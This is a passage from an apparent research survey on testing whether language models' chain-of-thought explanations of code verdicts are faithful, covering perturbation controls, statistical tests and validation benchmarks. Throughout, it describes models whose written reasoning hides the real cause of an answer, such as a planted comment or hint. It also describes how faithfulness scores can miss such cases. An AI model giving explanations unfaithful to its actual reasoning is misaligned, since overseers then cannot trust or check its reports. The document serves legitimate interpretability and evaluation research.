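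The same approach could work for code equivalence, using the original `largest` and the repaired version that starts with `m = items[0]`. A researcher would ask these questions in separate conversations:

- "Do these functions return the same result for every non-empty list of integers?"
- "Is there a non-empty list of integers for which these functions return different results?"

The right answers are "no" and "yes". A model might answer "yes" to both. For the first question, it could argue that both functions scan the list and keep the larger item. For the second, it could point out that `[-3, -1]` gives 0 in one function and -1 in the other. The word "non-empty" rules out the empty list as an easy example of a difference.

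Reversing the question would also help to interpret DeepSeek-Coder's results. The model labeled nearly every pair of programs equivalent, which could reflect a bias toward the word "yes" or a judgment that the programs behave alike. If it also output "yes" when asked whether some input makes the programs behave differently, a bias toward "yes" would be more likely.

A contradiction on one pair would not show that either explanation was unfaithful. Asking for a list that separates the functions encourages the model to search for one, so it may find a difference it had missed before. The researcher should therefore include pairs that really are equivalent, such as `largest` before and after renaming `m` to `best`. If the model says that some list separates those functions, the researcher can ask which one and run both functions on it.

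## Controls that a perturbation test needs

An edit always changes the wording along with whatever it targets, so a raw rate of changed answers can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the rewording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence of each question. The two rates did not differ significantly. Without the second rate, the first would look like sensitivity to gender.

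A perturbation test needs controls whether it edits the explanation or the code. A control is a comparison run that leaves out the change being studied and keeps everything else as similar as possible, so the researcher can see how much of the result remains without that change.

### Rerunning and rewording

The easiest control is to run the unedited input several times for each program, with the same sampling settings, and measure how often the verdict changes without an edit (the noise floor). The researcher then compares this rate with how often the verdict changes after the edit. The reruns have to follow the same procedure as the test. If the researcher cuts the explanation after the edited sentence and lets the model continue, they also need to cut the unedited explanation at the same place. Otherwise the comparison includes the effect of the cut as well as the edit.

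Reruns can't show whether the edit's meaning changed the verdict or whether any edit to the text would have. To find out, the researcher needs a neutral edit of the same length in the same place. In the explanation of `largest`, the harmful edit changes "`m` starts at 0" to "`m` starts at the first item". A matching neutral edit is "`m` starts at the value 0", which also replaces one word with three. If both edits change the verdict equally often, the false claim has no measurable effect of its own.

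To match the control edit to the gender swap, Yang and colleagues measured what share of the tokens (words or parts of words) the swap had changed, then had a language model reword the question by about the same share. If 50 attempts missed the target, they used the closest one that changed fewer tokens than the target. This keeps the control from being too disruptive, but a control that is slightly too mild can make the targeted edit look more important than it is.

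With this baseline, they repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

An edit meant to be neutral may not be. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed more answers than their deliberate mistakes did, so someone should check that each neutral edit keeps the original claims. The editing tool can also leave traces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured these by having an image editor redraw pictures with an instruction to preserve their content. For explanations, the researcher can ask the model that writes the false sentences to also rewrite the original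 sentences without changing their meaning.

### Text from another item

Replacing a sentence with a false one removes the original information and points to a different verdict. To separate these effects, the researcher can instead replace the original sentence with one of the same length from another program's explanation, such as a remark about a sorting function. If the false sentence "`m` starts at the first item" changes more verdicts than the irrelevant remark does, losing the original sentence can't be the whole cause.

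Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used such a swap to test whether some steps in a chain of thought are idle. They studied open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions, not code. They estimated from each model's internal activity when it had settled on its answer, and looked for later steps that barely changed this estimate. They then replaced one such step with text of the same length from a similar step in another problem's chain, leaving the rest in place. As controls, they damaged a nearby step and a randomly chosen step in the same chain.

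Across 1,733 chains, replacing the supposedly idle step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the nearby step and 2.1 for the random one. Because the test made all three edits to the same chains, differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the gap.

The researchers' conclusion that the models actively ignored the idle steps is too strong. The gaps are about two points, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, but they average out large effects in opposite directions. The swap lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on one set of logic problems and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects, and neither effect would have appeared if the models had ignored these steps.

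Another control is to shuffle the inserted text. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The experimenters inserted the rationale from a run in which the model had seen different evidence, then had the model rebuild its decision. The coherent rationale moved accuracy towards the other run's answer by 28.3 points more than the same tokens in shuffled order. The words alone therefore did not produce the full effect, though the strangeness of shuffled text may have contributed to the difference.

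For code, a researcher could insert a model's explanation of the repaired `largest` into a review of the faulty version, once intact and once shuffled.

### What the model can do without the explanation

An unchanged verdict after a harmful edit to the explanation shows very little if the model can reach the same verdict from the code alone. The control is to give the model only the code and ask for an immediate verdict.

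This is the first of three prerequisites that Garcia proposes for any study that damages a chain of thought. The second is to report where the chain states its answer, and the third is to damage every part of the chain. Let $\mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{D})$ be the model's accuracy on a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$ when it has the intact chain, and $\mathrm{acc}_{\emptyset}(\mathcal{D})$ its accuracy with the question only. A study has what Garcia calls the question-solvability confound if

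$$\mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{D}) - \mathrm{acc}_{\emptyset}(\mathcal{D}) \leq \epsilon$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$. In practice, Garcia requires the model to do significantly better with the chain than without it, using a paired test at the 5% level. Only then should the researcher interpret what happens when the chain is damaged.

A model may use its explanation even when it could manage without it. Suppose a model judges 90% of programs correctly with its explanation and 88% from the code alone. Garcia says that such a model bypasses the explanation entirely, but these accuracies don't show whether the model uses the explanation when it is there.

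The test can also miss a real benefit if the sample is small. On 60 difficult problems, Qwen 2.5-3B got 18.3% right with the chain and 8.3% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A large average gap can instead overstate the benefit, because the average can include many programs that the model judges easily from the code.

For code review, it helps to compare the code-only verdict with the original one for each program, and to record both whether they match and whether the code-only verdict is right. The match matters even when the verdict is wrong, because wrong verdicts need explaining too.

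### The stated conclusion and the position of the edit

Garcia's second prerequisite is a check for copying. The researcher finds where the explanation states the verdict, removes that statement from both the original and the edited version, and repeats the test. If the harmful edit no longer has an effect, the earlier effect probably came from the stated verdict rather than the reasons.

Removing the stated answer can cause new problems. Garcia first replaced the answer line in arithmetic solutions with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." This led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. A plainer placeholder raised its accuracy from 6% to 27%, still far below the 61% it achieved with the answer line. Researchers should therefore compare damaged and undamaged explanations in the same format, and check that the model still performs reasonably on the undamaged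 ones.

The third control is to damage the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning chain separately. On one set of problems, where the chains did not state the answer at the end, damaging the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while damaging the last third cut it only to 70%. On school mathematics problems whose solutions ended with the answer, damaging the last third did the most harm. A researcher who tested only one position could have concluded from either set that the chain hardly mattered.

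Testing one position at a time still misses redundant sentences, so the researcher should also delete sentences in groups. But deleting more text does more damage whatever its content, so the researcher should compare each result with the effect of deleting the same number of other sentences from the same explanation.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a method around such random baselines. They mainly tested a different kind of explanation, a set of input words that a measure of the model's internal activity marks as important. They keep the top 20% of the words, delete the rest, and measure how much of the model's original score remains. They then do the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. If $M$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is how many of them do at least as well as the explanation, the p-value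 is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}.$$

In their example, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a film review beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. But the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so even this result could fairly easily be chance. When they replaced the other words with words from different reviews instead of deleting them, the win rate fell to 68%. They recommend using both methods and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

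The baselines made a large difference when Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with ERASER, an older benchmark that uses raw scores, on reasoning steps from ten models across six tasks. In 44% of cases, the two methods disagreed about whether removing the steps mattered, and in 92% of those disagreements only ERASER found that it did. For Llama-70B on film reviews, the raw score was 0.86 out of 1, but the chosen text beat only 20% of the random alternatives, so removing almost any text would have produced a high score.

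A short explanation leaves few alternatives to compare. Four sentences contain only six pairs, so deleting the pair judged most important would have the largest effect one time in six by chance alone. Basu and Chakraborty's preliminary version for reasoning steps removes random groups making up 20% of the steps, rounded down, so it would remove nothing from a four-sentence explanation. Researchers studying short code explanations would have to remove a larger share and combine results across many programs.

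### Continuing the text or asking again

After editing a sentence, the researcher can cut the explanation there and make the model continue, as Jia and Mu did. Alternatively, the researcher can show the model the whole edited explanation and ask for the verdict in a new turn. The two procedures let the model do different things:

| | Forced continuation | New turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences after the edit | The model writes new ones | The original ones remain |
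| Copying the old conclusion | Impossible if it came after the edit | Possible unless the researcher removes it |
| Correcting the error | In the new sentences or internally | Internally, or in writing if the prompt allows it |
| Judging the code again | Possible | Possible |

Forced continuation is better for testing whether an error spreads through the rest of the reasoning, and it also produces text to examine. Jia and Mu found that words from the planted sentence appeared more often in continuations that ended with a wrong answer than in those that bypassed the error. This makes it less likely that the wrong answers were coincidences. For `largest`, the researcher could check whether the continuation uses the first item as the starting value before the model answers "correct".

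Asking for a one-word verdict in a new turn is better for measuring the direct effect of the edited sentence, because the text after that sentence stays the same. This method can also fail to detect that a sentence is important. If the explanation still says that the function returns 0 for `[-3, -1]`, the model can base its verdict on that statement instead.

Swaroop and colleagues measured the effect of perturbing a step both when the model wrote a new continuation and when the later steps stayed fixed. They also measured the effect of removing the step and everything after it. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, before they trained it to score higher, the log-probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.58 with a new continuation, 0.43 with the later steps fixed, and 3.47 with the steps removed. They say that a new continuation usually gives higher scores than fixed steps, but for Mistral-7B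 on another set of arithmetic problems, the new continuation gave 1.04 and the fixed steps gave 2.05. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it, and a neutral edit is a fair control only if it is tested with the same procedure.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

Counts of changed verdicts miss smaller shifts in the model's probabilities. If the model's provider reveals these probabilities, a researcher can record the probability of "correct" and "incorrect" after each version of the explanation, then compare the shift after the harmful edit with the shift after the neutral one for each program. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the probabilities for each question detected effects far more reliably than rates of changed answers did.

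Probabilities can also make the early-answering test more sensitive. Let $a$ be the original verdict, $q$ the code and the request, and $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_n)$ the sentences of the explanation. Swaroop and colleagues define the truncation score of sentence $i$ as

$$s_i^{\text{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the probability of "incorrect" is 0.98 with the whole explanation of `largest`, 0.90 with only the first sentence, and 0.60 with no explanation. The score for the second sentence is $\log(0.98/0.90)$ (about 0.09), and the score for the first is $\log(0.98/0.60)$ (about 0.49). Removing the first sentence also removes the other three, so the score for the first measures how much the whole explanation adds rather than how important that sentence is.

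This test adds no false or irrelevant text, so it avoids the problems such text can cause. But it removes the stated verdict along with the reasons. To separate their effects, the researcher can leave the verdict out of $r$ from the start.

Log-probabilities can understate a change when the model is nearly certain. In the donor swaps, most of the answers had a probability close to 1, and Li and colleagues found smaller effects on probabilities than on regenerated answers. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-probability by only 0.009, even though the other verdict has become ten times as likely. Reporting the probabilities of both verdicts makes such a change visible.

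If the model writes more reasoning before its verdict, the verdict's probability depends on what it happens to write, so the researcher has to average over several continuations. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the researcher can estimate them from the share of runs that end in each verdict.

### Checking edits to the code

A researcher who edits the code also has to check that the edit had the intended effect. Otherwise, what looks like a mistake by the model may be a mistake in the test.

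For a behaviour-preserving edit, an equivalence checker tries to prove that the two versions always return the same result, usually within stated limits on the inputs. For a function as small as `largest`, trying every input within a limited range is almost as good. A computer can run both versions on all 2,800 lists of one to four integers between -3 and 3 in a fraction of a second.

A single input that gives different results proves that an edit changed the code's behaviour. But the right verdict on the code may still be the same, as when `m = 0` becomes `m = -1`. The researcher should therefore also compare each version with a trusted solution, such as Python's built-in `max`, and use the results to label the right verdict for each.

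*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) shows the value of exact labels on a simpler task. The models had to work out which points in a network could be reached from a starting point, and they reasoned through internal states instead of written text. The researchers changed one premise at a time and used an exact search to check whether the right answer had changed. On 345 matched problems, late in training, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it. As with DeepSeek-Coder's verdicts on equivalent programs, accuracy on the answer-preserving edits alone would have been misleading.

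### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher has a model review 200 programs and explain its verdicts. The researcher makes one harmful edit to each explanation, and separately a neutral edit of the same length and in the same place. The numbers are invented:

| | Neutral edit changes the verdict | Neutral edit leaves it the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edit changes the verdict | 12 | 48 | 60 |
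| Harmful edit leaves it the same | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The harmful edit changes 30% of the verdicts and the neutral edit 12%, an excess of 18 percentage points. Programs on which both edits have the same result cancel out, so the excess depends only on the 48 verdicts that changed under the harmful edit alone and the 12 that changed under the neutral edit alone:

$$\frac{48 - 12}{200} = 0.18.$$

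With $b = 48$, $c = 12$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{60 - 6.48}}{200} \approx 0.037.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 25 points. This calculation assumes the programs are independent. If the researcher makes several edits to each explanation, the results for one program will tend to resemble each other, and treating them as if they came from separate programs would make the interval too narrow.

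The interval is well above zero, so the damaged content affects the model's answers on some of the programs. Random variation and rewording would have changed the answers about equally often under both edits. The researcher should still check the direction of the changes. If the false sentences imply that the functions are correct, most of the extra changes should be from "incorrect" to "correct".

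The result does not show which explanations the model relied on. If incidental changes are equally common under both edits, about 12 of the 48 verdicts that changed only under the harmful edit changed incidentally. The result also does not show that the model ignored the other 140 explanations, since the model may have corrected the false sentence or used other sentences that support the same verdict.

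If the researcher reran one of the 48 programs many times and the harmful edit changed its verdict almost every time, that would show that the planted sentence can change this verdict, but not that the original explanation was faithful.

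## How perturbation scores fare where the truth is known

Good controls show more clearly what an edit did, but not whether explanations with high scores are more faithful than those with low scores. Checking this requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Many studies use the scores without such a check. *CASE*, for example, evaluates its training method partly by replacing the chain of thought with dots on 500 questions and treating a larger share of changed answers as a sign of greater faithfulness.

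Mohammad and colleagues describe faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to approximate it by constructing cases with a known cause or by asking experts. A second perturbation score can't serve as ground truth, because mechanisms that respond identically to the edits will get identical scores whether or not they are faithful.

### Implanting a known reason

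In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set up pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the first.

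They then compute a faithfulness score $F$ for both explanations using the same copy of the model. Let $\bar\varepsilon_i$ be the explanation that is faithful to that copy, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ the unfaithful one, and $Z$ the set of pairs. They call the following measure causal diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i \in Z} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) = F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) < F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \end{cases}$$

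A score that always ranks the faithful explanation higher gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Besides fact-checking, Zaman and Srivastava used analogies, object counting and questions that require several facts. None of the tasks involved code. In one counting question, the model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit", and the right answer is two. A copy of the model that was edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers two, but it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit.

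The table gives the results for the four edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. The first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
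| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the filler-token test did best overall, although results varied by task and model. Adding mistakes, the test closest to damaging a sentence in the explanation of `largest`, was never much better than guessing. These scores measure how much the probability of the answer changes. Scores based only on whether the answer changed generally did worse, since they can't distinguish two explanations when neither edit changes the answer.

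The success of filler tokens may say little about the filler itself. The score is the probability of the answer $a$ with the explanation in place, minus its probability with filler instead. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced every explanation with the same short filler. The second probability is then identical for both explanations in a pair, provided the answer is the same, so it cancels:

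$$F(\bar\varepsilon) - F(\tilde\varepsilon) = P(a \mid x, \bar\varepsilon) - P(a \mid x, \tilde\varepsilon).$$

The comparison then depends only on which intact explanation makes the answer more probable. The results fit this account. On fact-checking, Qwen's diagnosticity in this version was 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars or dashes.

In the main experiments, the researchers implanted each false fact by writing it into the prompt. An explanation that contradicts the prompt will tend to support the answer less than one that agrees with it. Someone checking a code review has one explanation and no matched alternative to compare it with, so these results don't show that the filler test could judge that explanation.

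The labels also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked how often an edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so nearly always on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, which relied on false claims about well-known capital cities. A test's low score on the analogies could therefore be due to failed edits rather than a flaw in the test.

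The main experiments also used explanations that the researchers supplied, whereas the explanations that matter in code review are written by the model. When Qwen wrote its own, the diagnosticity of filler tokens on fact-checking was only 0.485, and paraphrasing did best overall. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two types of explanation were not statistically significant. They also found that Qwen's explanations often failed to reflect the edits on the analogy and counting tasks, which makes the labels for those tasks doubtful.

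Results still varied by task with larger models. With a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the filler-token test worked well on counting, with a diagnosticity of 0.90, but its diagnosticity on analogies was 0.22, meaning it tended to rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones.

### Answers that reveal their source

Another approach is to choose tasks where the answer itself shows how the model reached it. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark that takes this approach. According to *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026), BonaFide builds its labels from correct answers given outright and from answers that follow a wrong hint. If a model gives a wrong answer that it would almost never give without the hint, the hint is very likely the cause.

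The same idea works for some questions about code. Suppose a comment above `largest` falsely gives 17 as the result of `largest([4, 9, 2])`, and a researcher asks a model what the call returns. No plausible mistake in tracing the loop gives 17, so a model that answers 17 almost certainly took the number from the comment. If its explanation is that it traced the loop, the explanation is unfaithful.

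Readers can't identify the source of a verdict such as "incorrect" in this way, so a score that works on these tasks may not work on code review.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) cites BonaFide as reporting AUROCs below chance for perturbation scores. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen faithful explanation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so a lower value means the score tends to rank unfaithful explanations above faithful ones.

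Zaman and Srivastava dispute labels based on hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out much of what a model computes. In some models, more than half of the explanations flagged by the hint test were faithful according to other measures. This supports their argument only weakly, because those measures need validating too. Whichever term is used for the omission, someone repairing a program needs to know if a comment decided the verdict on it.

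Pan and Pan used tasks in which a program can calculate the right answer after any edit, so they could check whether a model's answer changed as it should, even when its original answer was wrong. The tasks were multi-step arithmetic, logic circuits, and working out which points in a network were connected. Of the validation tasks, these are the closest to code, because finding the answer is much like running a small program.

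This allowed them to measure the effect of a common shortcut, which is to score only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Jia and Mu did this when they damaged chains of thought. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise. Scoring only the correct answers shifts the average by

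$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

Suppose a model judges 60 of 100 programs correctly and responds properly to the edit on 48 of those 60. It also responds properly on 20 of the 40 programs it misjudges. The rate of proper responses is 80% for the correctly judged programs but 68% overall, so leaving out the misjudged programs raises the rate by 12 percentage points.

In Pan and Pan's main run of 1,000 arithmetic tasks with GLM-5.3, scoring only the correct answers raised the result by 7.4 points. The result also rose in the other three model set-ups they tested. Difficulty is part of the reason, because tasks with more operations tend to lower both accuracy and the rate of proper responses. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap in the main run.

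However, a model can respond correctly to an edit and still give an unfaithful explanation, so these tasks provide only part of the ground truth a benchmark needs.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems also had a known answer after each edit. In Qwen3-4B, 111 answers changed as predicted only when they edited the text, and 14 only when they replaced the model's internal representation of the step. The gap between the two tests was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step problems. If the internal test is closer to the truth, text edits exaggerate the model's reliance on the step most on the easiest problems. But the two tests may partly measure different things, because the model can read and respond to an edited sentence, which it can't do with an internal replacement.

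### Labels from human readers

Researchers can also ask people to label explanations. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts in language-model reasoning labeled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the chains in answer to questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, but not code.

The experts saw the question, the chain of thought and the answer. They were asked to look for signs that the chain was not the real reasoning, not to judge whether the answer was right. The most common sign was a skipped step, and the second most common was an argument that dwelt on the chosen option and neglected the others. Such signs can make a reader suspicious, but a model may also leave out a step because it is obvious.

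The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. These values describe their final agreement, after they had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. They show that two people can settle on a reading of the text, but not that their reading matches what happened inside the model.

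One published example shows how uncertain a label can be. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because they thought it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows naturally from the word's Greek origin, and it is hard to see what the model overturned.

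Shen and colleagues compared the labels with the results of several automatic methods, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unfaithful chains a method finds with the share of the chains it flags that are unfaithful. Adding mistakes scored 66.7 on Llama-3.1-8B's algebra chains, where random guessing scored 37.4, but only 15.4 on GPT-4o-mini's biomedical chains, where guessing scored 37.5.

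Language models prompted to judge the chains usually agreed most closely with the experts. But a prompt Shen and colleagues published for such a judge describes unfaithful reasoning in much the same terms as the experts' instructions, and the judge reads the same text as the experts. The judge could therefore agree with them because it applies their criteria well, even if those criteria often miss the real cause of an answer.

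### A score that points the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues audited FaithCoT-Bench and looked closely at its score for removing steps. For a chain of $T$ steps ending in the answer $a^*$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a^* \mid \text{chain}) - P(a^* \mid \text{chain without step } i)\right|.$$

In the audit, a faithful chain outscored an unfaithful one only about a third of the time (AUROC 0.349, on 633 chains from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Faithful chains are supposed to score higher, because a higher score means the answer depends more on the written steps.

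The audit compared this with two other signals on the same chains. One was whether the answer was wrong, which requires an answer key. The other was GPT-4o-mini's judgement after reading the chain without the key.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

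On all 1,303 labelled chains, the judge scored 0.782. Whether the answer was wrong was itself a good predictor of the human labels, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. The removal score was indistinguishable from guessing on wrong answers and did worst on right answers, where the task is to tell a sound explanation from a rationalization.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. Its answer then hardly changes, so its explanation gets a low score. The same ability lets a model silently repair a planted error.

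For `largest`, suppose the model finds the fault in `m = 0` and reports it, giving "incorrect" a probability of 0.98. Removing each of the four sentences in turn gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.96. The changes are 0.01, 0, 0.03 and 0.02, so the score is 0.015.

Now suppose the comment "old version, fails tests" leads the model to reject the repaired function, and it invents a fault in the loop. It gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.80, and removing each of four sentences leaves 0.50, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.65. The score is 0.15, ten times as high, although this explanation is the unfaithful one. (Both sets of probabilities are invented.)

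The suggested reason for the low scores is convincing, but the audit's explanation of the high ones is less so. According to the audit, a rationalization tied to a predetermined answer can't recover when a step is missing. But if the answer had been predetermined, removing a step should make little difference. The model may instead have been uncertain all along, so that any change to the text shifted its probabilities.

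The score may mainly separate problems the model finds easy from all the others. Faithful chains with right answers averaged 0.230, well below the other three groups. The averages were 0.371 for faithful chains with wrong answers, 0.397 for unfaithful chains with wrong answers and 0.405 for unfaithful chains with right answers. Comparing chains that start with the same probability would help to test this interpretation.

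Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the human experts could probably tell which answers were right, and may have been more willing to label the reasoning behind wrong answers unfaithful. This could explain why wrong answers predict the labels so well, but it can't by itself explain the reversal among right answers, because all of those chains reached the right answer.

The labels have also changed. Shen and colleagues' paper reports 185 unfaithful chains with right answers, while the version used in the audit has 107, despite containing more chains overall. Chains with wrong answers make up about 52% of the unfaithful chains by the paper's counts, compared with 69% in the audit's version.

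To avoid relying on the experts, Angdembay and colleagues used hints to build another set of chains. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint towards the right answer. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint, they labelled the chain unfaithful. They compared these chains with ones for problems the model had solved unaided. The removal score again tended to rate the unfaithful chains as more faithful, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

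Two problems weaken this confirmation. The chains labelled faithful came from problems the model could already solve, so the comparison again mixes faithfulness with difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. When the researchers reran Llama once without the hint on the problems behind its unfaithful chains, it solved 59% of them. In some of the chains labelled unfaithful, the model may therefore have solved the problem itself on the second try.

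### What this means for verdicts on code

Zaman and Srivastava compared two explanations of the same answer to the same question, so question difficulty was the same for both. FaithCoT-Bench compares explanations of different questions, where difficulty can affect the score as much as faithfulness does. This may partly explain why removing text worked fairly well in some of Zaman and Srivastava's tests but gave scores in the wrong direction in the audit.

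The audit's problem also arises when someone scores the explanations of 200 different programs. A short function like `largest`, with a fault visible in one line, would probably get a low score even if its explanation were perfectly faithful, while a long program that leaves the model unsure could get a high score with an unfaithful explanation. Neither FaithCoT-Bench nor Zaman and Srivastava's tasks include verdicts on code, so we don't know whether the reversal would occur with code. Until someone checks, a researcher can't assume that a higher removal score means a more faithful code explanation.

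A benchmark for code could use the function with two defects, which starts with `m = 0` and also skips the last item. A researcher would train one copy of a model to check only starting values and another to check only which items the loop covers. Both copies should reject the function. The explanation "`m` starts at 0" would be true of the code but faithful only to the first copy. A judge that reads only the text would have to rate it the same for both copies.

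The half-repaired versions of the function would show whether the training had worked. The copy that checks only starting values should approve the version that starts with `m = items[0]` but still skips the last item. The other copy should approve the version that starts with `m = 0` but covers every item. Both verdicts are wrong, which is useful because the benchmark needs faithful explanations of wrong verdicts as well as right ones. For the copy that checks only starting values, the cases would be:

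| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict: rejects the function with both defects | "`m` starts at 0" | "The loop skips the last item" |
| Wrong verdict: approves the function that only skips the last item | "The starting value is right" | "The loop covers every item" |

If each cell held equal numbers of explanations, a score could no longer succeed just by predicting which verdicts are wrong. The researcher would also need to include explanations that the copies wrote themselves, since results on supplied text may not carry over to them.

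An ordinary reviewer is more complicated than a model trained to check one thing, so the benchmark should also include models without that training and a planted cause, such as the comment "old version, fails tests". The researcher would have the model review each program many times with and without the comment, and keep only programs where the comment nearly always changes the verdict, to avoid labelling an explanation unfaithful when the verdict changed by chance. Some of these should be faulty programs that the model approves without the comment, so that the comment sometimes leads to the right verdict.

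## Wrong reasoning and unfaithful reasoning about code

Checking whether an explanation is true is easier for code than for most subjects, because anyone can run the program. If a model writes that `largest` returns 0 for `[-3, -1]`, a reader can check by calling the function. A claim about every input, such as "the function is right whenever the list contains 0 or a positive number", needs a proof, although one failing run refutes it. Neither a run nor a proof can show what the person who wrote a vague specification wanted.

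These checks also can't show whether the model reached its verdict for the reason it gave. Suppose the comment "old version, fails tests" appears above the original `largest`, and the model gives the right verdict, "incorrect". There are four possibilities:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True of the code | The model finds the fault in `m = 0` and reports it | The comment decides the verdict, and the model writes about `m = 0` |
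| False of the code | The model misreads the loop as skipping the last item and reports that | The comment decides the verdict, and the model writes that the loop skips the last item |

Running the function confirms the claim about `m` and refutes the claim about the loop. But it can't show which explanations are faithful, because the comment doesn't affect what the function returns. To find that out, a researcher has to rerun the model without the comment or look for the comment's influence inside the model.

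A false but faithful explanation accurately reports the model's mistaken reasoning about the code. A developer who acts on it will repair the wrong line, but someone studying the model will learn what it got wrong.

### Wrong causes in vulnerability reports

Lu and colleagues also used their 114 real vulnerabilities and patches to measure how often models correctly judged a program vulnerable or safe but gave the wrong reason. They used two prompts, one of which named the type of vulnerability to look for. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a reference that it had drafted from patches and developers' discussions and that human experts had confirmed.

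In 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%), the stated reasoning did not match the reference. The mismatch rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. Two of the researchers checked the judge's labels on 400 outputs and found that 9% of the mismatch labels and 1.5% of the match labels were wrong. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the true mismatch rate is about 29%.

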